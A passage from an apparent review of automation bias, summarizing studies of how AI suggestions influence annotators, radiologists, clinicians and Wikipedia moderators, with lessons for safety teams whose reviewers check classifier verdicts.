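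The researchers measured the experts' agreement with GPT-4 using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.44 when the experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw the suggestions. It rose on all four transcripts, by 9 to 48 percentage points.

GPT-4's measured precision also rose, from 44% against the labels experts made alone to 71% against the labels they made with its suggestions, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. By the formula above, those averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.50 and 0.75, an increase close to the one among the online workers.

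The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only four experts. Each expert worked both with and without suggestions, and half began with them, which controls for some differences between people. The direction of the effect was consistent and matched that of the much larger experiment on online workers, so the effect is hard to attribute to chance.

Unlike the online workers, the experts became much faster, going from an average of 96 words a minute to 225, excluding one expert who was interrupted. That is about the pace of ordinary reading, so they can't have spent long weighing 20 topics for each paragraph. Without the suggestions, they would probably have spent some of the time they saved forming their own judgments. All four said afterwards that they would like to use LLM suggestions in their work.

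In an earlier stage, Choi and colleagues also looked at how suggestions affect which categories people think of. Two experts listed the topics in their transcripts without suggestions, and two started from GPT-4's list. The first pair agreed on a combined list of 27 topics, while the second settled on 12, mostly merging or removing GPT-4's topics and adding few of their own. All four experts then drew up a final list of 20 topics, five of which were not on GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it came up in only about 6% of the paragraphs.

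The pairs read different transcripts, so their lists are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests a risk that agreement scores don't measure. Reviewers who sort conversations into a model's list of harms may label every conversation sensibly and still miss a new kind of harm, because the list has no category for it.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market for how worried the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. The same annotators worked without suggestions in the first round and corrected labels from an LLM in the second. They agreed with each other much more in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The LLM's own labels showed no similar shift, which counts against the idea that the comments had changed.

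Practice might explain part of the rise in agreement, since the round with suggestions always came second. Still, people whose opinions had differed in the first round gave more similar answers in the second, which Francis and colleagues regard as a loss of genuine differences in perspective. Such differences can be informative in safety review. If three of five reviewers see a threat in a message and two see a joke, the message is probably ambiguous, but a displayed verdict might lead all five to give the same answer.

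### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

If people accept suggestions partly to save effort, making corrections more laborious should lead to fewer of them. Beck and colleagues tested this in their experiment on company emissions, in which 2,784 online workers each checked ten figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. They varied three things at random:

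- Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

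Workers who had to enter a correct figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics and time on the task. Although the extra work didn't reduce overall accuracy, it made people more deferential, which is bad for a safety team whose reviewers are there to catch a classifier's mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether each suggestion is correct and another fix the wrong ones.

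Neither of the other two changes had a meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers noticeably more suspicious of the rest, though any who missed those errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Safety classifiers make many mistakes of this last kind, such as treating a novelist's question about poison as a request for instructions. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

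Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the workers had answered six questions about AI at least a week earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who were more skeptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct ones. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI.

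These results don't justify simply hiring skeptics. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes but could not assign them at random, so some other trait might explain the difference. Skepticism was also unusually useful in this task because most of the suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose skeptics catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but reject 5 points more of the right ones. Their accuracy would be 3.6 points higher than other people's when four out of seven suggestions are wrong, but 3.5 points lower when only one in ten is wrong.

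A team might accept that loss if it mainly wants to find the classifier's errors. Beck and colleagues also point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems themselves.

### Studies that found little change

Some researchers have found that annotators stay critical of suggested labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), two groups of annotators accepted about 70% of the suggested labels for tweets, and this share barely changed over time, so they weren't becoming more trusting with practice. However, a stable acceptance rate doesn't rule out anchoring, since the suggestions could have influenced annotators equally throughout.

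*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) contains a more direct test. Experts labeled some texts a second time without being told they had seen them before. Those who received suggestions were about as consistent with their own earlier labels as those who did not, so the suggestions seem to have changed few of their decisions. However, the experts who received suggestions agreed with each other slightly more, which the researchers took as a sign of some bias.

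The most recent counterexample is *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), a pilot study of video labeling. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each one as normal or abnormal (a crime, an accident or a catastrophe). Each person labeled five videos with a model's suggested segments and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23%, and the researchers saw no large shift away from the human consensus.

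*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. It compares labels using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two people divide and label a video identically and about 0 when they match only by chance. Labels made with suggestions scored 0.64 against the consensus, and those made without scored 0.63. Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more with suggestions (0.67) than without (0.62).

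The main reason for caution is that the consensus combined the labels of all six people who annotated each video, three with suggestions and three without. If the suggestions pulled three people toward the same segment boundary, they would have pulled the consensus toward it as well. Suppose those three place the start of a fight at 12 seconds, where the model put it, while the other three choose 9, 12 and 15 seconds. The majority answer is then 12 seconds, and the people with suggestions seem to match human opinion perfectly. Comparing their labels with a consensus of only the unassisted annotators would be a fairer test.

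Another of the paper's measurements is some evidence that the suggestions did influence annotators. The researchers scored how visually similar the frames within each segment were, using the same family of image model that had produced the suggestions. The score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them, as it would if annotators had adopted boundaries that suited the model. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions made people's boundaries less erratic, which is also plausible. Both explanations could be true, since a group that adopts one model's boundaries becomes more consistent.

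The design may also have weakened any anchoring. Annotators had to watch the whole video before they began, so they could form their own impression of events first. They also had to copy each suggested segment into their own workspace before they could use it. Choosing between "normal" and "abnormal" may leave less room for influence than choosing among 20 overlapping themes. The study did not vary any of these features, so we can't tell which of them mattered, and with 18 volunteers it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers have released the model's suggestions and the annotators' edits, so others can check how closely the final labels followed the suggestions.

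## AI suggestions shown to clinicians

Most of the annotators in these experiments were online workers with little training in the task, but wrong suggestions also mislead doctors, who train for years and know that a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. In experiments, experienced doctors resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do, but not reliably. In one study, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their cases right when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer.

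### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists report what they see on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023) lists the categories: 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign finding that needs an early recheck, 4 a suspicious finding and 5 a likely cancer. Category 0 means the radiologist needs more images, and 6 means a biopsy has already confirmed cancer. Rating a finding 4 rather than 3 can lead to a biopsy instead of another appointment.

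Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that the radiologists wrongly believed came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
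|---|---|---|---|
| A few months at most | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| About 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that checked its staff only on those cases could not have told a beginner from someone with 11 years' experience. A safety team could have the same problem if it audits its reviewers mainly on easy items, which the classifier also gets right.

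Beginners had some reason to defer. They rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Someone who has seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and knows nothing else about a system, could reasonably estimate a chance of about 92% that the next one is correct. (Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving 11 out of 12.) Only 70% of the next 40 suggestions were correct. So part of the effect may be a sensible response to a misleading record, much as Collins argued about the student predictions. This explains less of the effect on the very experienced radiologists, who had more confidence in their own ratings.

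The study's main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the errors would have happened anyway. The gap between the two columns also combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If beginners would have got 50% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have got 75% right, wrong suggestions account for nearly the whole gap.

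In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that an AI in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists can follow wrong suggestions, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

### Comparisons with unaided reading

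A more recent experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system, which outlined suspicious regions and gave each one a score out of 100, leaving out regions that scored below 10.

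The AI missed 14 of the cancers. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it six weeks later. The readers were therefore able to find most of these cancers unaided, and the additional misses with the AI were errors of omission.

Eye trackers showed the readers pausing on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers interpret this as a sign of less thorough searching. The difference is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so the readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

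On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, on which the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they read alone, but only two did so with the AI, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

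Alternatively, the readers may have marked fewer areas of any kind in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise the share of normal images they cleared. The design can't fully exclude this because the AI round always came second. However, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases that the AI got wrong, which a general change in strictness would not explain.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a smaller experiment led by Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, unaware that the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendations before deciding, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 readings (36%). The two least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60, and the two most experienced followed 18 of 60. With two people in each group, that gap could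 easily reflect individual differences, but Dratsch and colleagues found a gap in the same direction.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A real model may make the same error for a whole group of patients. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how such a model affected hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Of these clinicians, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without (The Hospitalist). Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Two of the cases had no AI predictions, to set a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

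Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) notes that explanations did not remove the harm from the biased predictions.

The biased model's harm is more than twice the standard model's benefit, but an average could easily hide it. Suppose an LLM judge behaves like the standard model on most conversations but like the biased one on those in a particular dialect, where it mistakes jokes for threats. If 5% of conversations are in that dialect and the two effects combine as a weighted average, reviewers' overall accuracy would rise by about 3.6 points, even though their accuracy on the dialect would fall by 11.3 points. The team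 would see that fall only if it measured the dialect separately. Overall accuracy would not fall until the dialect made up about 28% of conversations.

### Wrong advice from language models

The AI in these studies gave a category, a mark or a probability. A language model can also give reasons for its answer in fluent prose, as LLM judges often do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by such advice. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

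Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

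Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't be used to determine whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from the loss of good advice on three cases and the rest from the effect of bad advice.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group had no AI advice, while the others saw advice from GPT-4, including its real mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses matched its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

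Neither group was clearly more accurate than the radiologists without AI. Accuracy rose by 12 points in a third group, which saw the model's reasoning step by step, but this group also matched the model's wrong answers 30% of the time. Some of these matches would have occurred without the advice, because a misleading image can lead a radiologist and a model to the same wrong answer. The three formats also produced errors on different cases, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

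A colleague may mislead people just as easily as an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. This suggests that renaming an LLM judge's verdict "preliminary review" would not help, just as naming AI as the source of suggested tags made little difference to online workers.

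Correct advice also helps beginners most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased output removed much of the benefit. Hiding advice from a team's newest reviewers would protect them from its errors, but it would also withhold correct advice from the people who benefit most from it.

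Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate model. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why access helped so little. The physicians may have asked the model poor questions, or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

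### Screening programs with AI

The best evidence that AI suggestions can help comes from breast cancer screening. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, became common in US mammography before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He blames both the technology and the way radiologists read mammograms with it. Newer systems have done better.

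The strongest study is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI also gave radiologists decision support while they read, so MASAI combined AI routing of mammograms with AI output shown to radiologists.

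Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and include cancers that the radiologists missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

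*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI showed a prediction only when it was confident, either labeling the mammogram as normal or issuing a "safety net" warning that something was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays gives a reason to withhold unsure predictions, since they made the radiologists in that experiment less accurate.

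The PRAIM study included 260,739 women whose screening used AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 of these women, 17.6% more than in the comparison group, and recalled a smaller share for further tests, according to the medical review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the improvement.

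A third study, ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm, hid the AI's result during the first reading. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram. If the AI's score passed a cutoff, the mammogram went to a meeting where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, according to DOTmed. DOTmed also reports that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, which suggests that false alarms don't explain the lower recall rate.

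This looks like under-reliance, the reverse of what happened in the experiments with altered advice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the ScreenTrustCAD researchers also suspected that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when its flags were wrong and too rarely when they were right. If so, more trust in the AI would not have solved the problem, just as it would not have for the law school admission questions in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

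### Misses behind a good average

Clinicians can detect more cancers overall with AI and still detect far fewer of the ones it misses. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. The figures below for the 10 it misses are based on the fall in detection from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues found. The other figures are invented.

| Cancers | Number | Found without the AI | Found with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
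| Flagged by the AI | 90 | 66.6 (74%) | 76.5 (85%) |
| Missed by the AI | 10 | 7.1 (71%) | 3.9 (39%) |
| All | 100 | 73.7 | 80.4 |

The totals are almost the same as the sensitivities in MASAI, 73.8% and 80.5%. So MASAI's good result is possible whether radiologists missed many more of the cancers that the AI missed or no more of them than before. To find out, researchers could run the AI on the standard group's mammograms and compare how often radiologists missed low-scoring cancers in each group.

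There may be many of those low-scoring cancers. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In MASAI, one reader instead of two examined each mammogram that scored below 10. If that reader missed a cancer, the cause could have been the loss of the second reader or the influence of the AI's output, and the trial can't separate these two causes.

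AI support may help and harm radiologists through the same change in where they look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they detected cancer more accurately on average with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This helps if the AI has marked the right area, but makes it easier to miss a cancer elsewhere.

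### From mammograms to safety review

Screening resembles safety review in that most items are harmless. Screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, but 40 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer. The Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. He adds that if 0.4% of women have cancer and an AI removes half of the mammograms from the queue, the share among the rest only doubles to 0.8%. A safety queue can also remain mostly harmless after a classifier filters it.

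When positives are rare, people also have little chance to learn that a missing flag can be wrong. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and an AI flags 90% of the cancers and 6% of the healthy women. It leaves about 9,350 mammograms unflagged, and 6 of them, fewer than 1 in 1,500, show cancer. A radiologist who treated unflagged mammograms as healthy would almost always be right, so the habit could become strong.

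Safety review, like mammography screening, is repetitive. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch says the "repetitive and highly standardized nature of mammography screening" could encourage automation bias. Safety reviewers with hundreds of conversations to get through may also be in more of a hurry than the doctors in these experiments, several of whom took part in studies with no daily quota. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, which suggests that scores could influence hurried reviewers more strongly.

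The biggest difference between medicine and safety review is that clinicians can usually find out who was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and Taib and colleagues counted a mammogram as normal only if pathology or three years of follow-up supported that. Most conversations get no similar check. If a reviewer labels a scam "safe", the mistake may be discovered only if a victim complains or someone happens to reopen the case. A safety team therefore has no equivalent of the interval cancers counted in MASAI. Its reviewers also get less feedback, so experience may protect them less than it protects radiologists.

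People using a system may not notice that it is failing, even when the correct answer eventually becomes known. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to judge a model's accuracy across a population.

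Blind labels can reveal such failures in safety review, but reviewers who normally work with the score on screen may have lost some of the skill needed to supply them. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or season could explain the drop. If the cause was reliance on the AI, a safety team would get better blind labels from reviewers who had never worked with the score.

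## Warning flags and color bands

Most participants in these experiments knew that researchers were studying their decisions. Some of the best evidence from ordinary work comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers see colored warning flags as they check recent edits. A flag appears when an edit's score crosses a fixed cutoff, so researchers can compare edits that barely qualified for a flag with edits that barely missed one, and they found that moderators sometimes treated these two groups very differently.

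### From a score to a color

In the invented tool that rated the gift-card conversation, orange starts at 0.7 and red at 0.9, so a conversation that scores 0.69 gets no badge and one that scores 0.71 gets an orange badge. If the tool hides the number, even a reviewer who uses the badge sensibly will treat the two very differently. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 69% of the conversations scoring 0.69 break the rules. Suppose also that 80% of all conversations with an orange badge break the rules, but only 5% of those without a badge do, because most of those score near zero. A reviewer who knows these averages and sees only the badge should start from a 5% chance of a violation for the first conversation and 80% for the second. The correct figures are 69% and 71%, so the reviewer's estimate is slightly too high just above the cutoff and far too low just below it.

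Some tools have no score behind the color. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which checks clinicians' decisions during visits to clinics run by Penda, a health-care provider. A language model returns green, yellow or red, along with its reasons and an action to consider. Red interrupts the clinician, while green is unobtrusive. If clinicians respond more to red, the cause could be the color, the interruption, the reasons or the suggested action. Without a score, researchers also can't identify the red cases that were nearly yellow.

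### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo, or "revert", edits that damage it. A machine-learning system called ORES gives each edit a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that it is damaging. A tool called RCFilters then marks edits in the list of recent changes with colored dots and highlights. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The yellow cutoff is low, so it catches most of the damage along with many good edits. Most edits above the red cutoff are damaging, but a lot of damage falls below it. Moderators can choose which colors to see, and by default the tool displays only orange and red.

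TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) measured how much these flags changed what moderators did. Flagged edits are worse on average, so moderators would have reverted more of them even without the flags. To separate the effect of the flags from the quality of the edits, the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity. In *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, Wang and Zhu (2022) explain the method with an exam. To measure the effect of passing, one can compare students who barely passed with those who barely failed. The two groups have nearly the same ability, so a sudden difference in what happens to them afterwards probably comes from passing.

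The Wikipedia study covered 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020 and had four steps:

1. The researchers looked up the score each edit had received at the time, and the cutoffs then in force, which varied between languages and over time.
2. They kept edits with scores within 0.03 of a cutoff and left out edits by bots. About 14 million edits were this close to the yellow cutoff, 2.3 million to the orange one and 0.4 million to the red one. They analyzed a weighted sample of these.
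3. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.
4. They estimated how the chance of a revert rose with the score on each side of the cutoff, then measured the jump where the two curves met it.

The equation for the last step is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w + a × d + b × d × F + t × F

Here p is the chance of a revert, d is the distance of the score from the cutoff, and F is 1 for a flagged edit and 0 otherwise. The term w accounts for differences between language editions, while a and b let the slope differ on each side of the cutoff. The effect of the flag is t, which was 1.23 at the yellow cutoff. This multiplies the odds of a revert by e^1.23, or about 3.4. For an edit with a 5.6% chance of a revert, the flag raises the odds from 0.059 to 0.20, which is a 17% chance.

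The table gives the estimates for the English edition.

| Cutoff | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 5.6% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 25% | 47% | 2.7 |
| Red, "very likely damaging" | 73% | 80% | 1.5 |

An edit just below the red cutoff already qualifies for an orange flag, so the last row mostly measures the effect of changing the flag from orange to red and strengthening its wording. This row is also the least reliable, because bots on some editions revert edits above that cutoff.

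The figures average over all moderators, including those who used other tools or had a color turned off, so a flag's effect on moderators who saw it was probably larger.

### A follow-up with smaller effects

Wang and Zhu applied the same method to 4 million edits made in 2019 and 2020 across 17 language editions and found much smaller effects. Crossing the red cutoff raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 in the original study. At the yellow cutoff, t was only 0.02 overall.

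In small editions, those with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month, the yellow flag raised the chance of a revert by about 2.4 percentage points. Its effect was close to zero in medium and large editions. In large editions, the red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3.6 points. Wang and Zhu suggest that moderators in large communities use the tool to remove the worst vandalism quickly, while those in small ones try to catch everything that might be harmful.

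It is unclear why the two studies differ so much, even though they examined the same tool over nearly the same period. They used different sets of language editions, and the original study sampled the period right after each edition introduced the scoring system, when moderators may have paid more attention to it. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a 2026 post on his blog copyrighteous, Hill describes the follow-up as replicating much of the original work, which is fair for the direction of the overall effects but not for their size. A safety team shouldn't expect its own flags to double or triple the number of "unsafe" labels just because the original study found increases that large.

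Both studies assume that nothing except the flag changes at the cutoff. Editors could violate this assumption by adjusting their edits to score just below the cutoff, but few are likely to go to that trouble. Wang and Zhu also checked features such as an edit's length and number of links, and found no detectable difference between edits on either side.

### Who the flags affected

Wikipedia moderators can see whether an editor has an account. Unregistered editors have a reputation for vandalism, so moderators watch them more closely even without flags. In the original study, flagging narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors at the two lowest cutoffs.

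| Cutoff | Unregistered editors | Registered editors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 13.5% → 19.2% | 4.6% → 14.3% | 8.9 → 4.9 points |
| Orange | 33.5% → 50.2% | 15.5% → 44.5% | 18.0 → 5.7 points |

The gap narrowed because moderators reverted many more edits by registered editors, not because they became more lenient toward unregistered ones. This happened even though ORES overestimates how often unregistered editors do damage. Hill thinks the flags helped moderators notice damage by people they would normally have trusted. A flag could do the same in safety review, for example by drawing attention to a harmful request from a customer with a long, innocent history.

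But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. At the red cutoff, flagging affected unregistered editors slightly more than registered ones. Wang and Zhu found that flags narrowed the gap only at the yellow cutoff, and in medium-sized editions the yellow flag widened it. The original study also compared registered editors with and without a profile page, since a missing page usually marks a newcomer. The yellow flag made the treatment of these two groups much less equal. At that cutoff, the chance of a revert rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

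More equal treatment is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody had blind-labeled these edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead counted how often a third editor undid the revert. When the reverted edit came from an unregistered editor, this happened to 3.08% of reverts just below the orange cutoff and 2.81% just above it. At the red cutoff, the share fell from 3.33% to 2.92%. If moderators had been reverting good edits merely because of the flag, one would expect the share to be higher just above each cutoff.

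The total number of contested reverts still rose. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the orange cutoff, moderators reverted about 335 without the flag, and other editors restored about 10 of those. With the flag, moderators reverted about 502, and other editors restored about 14. The third editor is also a weak check, because many reverts may never get a second look, and an editor who does look may see the same flag and defer to it.

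### Attention and judgment

A flag can lead to more reverts by prompting moderators to open edits they would otherwise have scrolled past, or by making them think worse of the edits they open. In a post on copyrighteous, Hill notes that flagged edits are more visible and also appear more likely to be damaging.

The chance of a revert is the chance that a moderator opens an edit, multiplied by the chance that the moderator then reverts it. The study's data record only whether a revert happened. Either of these invented cases would produce the jump at the yellow cutoff:

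| What the flag changes | Edits opened | Opened edits reverted | All edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 14% → 42% | 40% → 40% | 5.6% → 17% |
| Judgment only | 28% → 28% | 20% → 60% | 5.6% → 17% |

Flags might affect only which edits moderators read, in which case they route attention and moderators judge each edit as independently as before. Or moderators might read the same edits but judge them more harshly, which could be anchoring or a sensible use of the flag. Regression discontinuity can't distinguish these cases because the flag appears at the same score threshold in both.

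Some of the results suggest that flags work by drawing attention to edits. Wang and Zhu found that the yellow flag raised reverts by about 0.5 points on articles with few active editors and had no detectable effect on busier ones, where someone would probably have read the edit anyway. Hill also uses attention to explain the result for registered editors. However, the difference between quiet and busy articles may instead arise because moderators on busy articles know the subject better and rely less on the flag when judging an edit.

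Bail decisions are a useful comparison because judges have to rule on every case, so a recommendation can't affect which cases they review. In the Kentucky cases that Albright studied, the recommendations attached to the algorithm's predictions changed in June 2011 while the predictions stayed the same, and lenient decisions increased. This is good evidence that a label based on a cutoff can change decisions about cases people would have reviewed anyway, at least when the label recommends an action.

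A safety team could look for the same effect in its own records. If reviewers must clear the whole queue, they open conversations that score 0.89 as well as those that score 0.91, but they see a red badge only on those that score 0.91. A jump in "unsafe" labels at 0.9 would mean that the badge had changed reviewers' judgment or how carefully they read. The team can't use the cutoff for entering the queue for this test, because nobody labels the conversations below it.

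The test is harder if the tool rescores a conversation after every message. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses this problem in hospitals, which send alerts when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. The highest score during a stay shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert, but an alert changes the patient's care and so may change later scores. Similarly, a red badge might prompt a reviewer to warn a user, whose next messages are then milder. Using the score on the screen when the reviewer first decided would avoid most of this problem.

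### Flags and recommendations

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a flag influences people less than a direct recommendation. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

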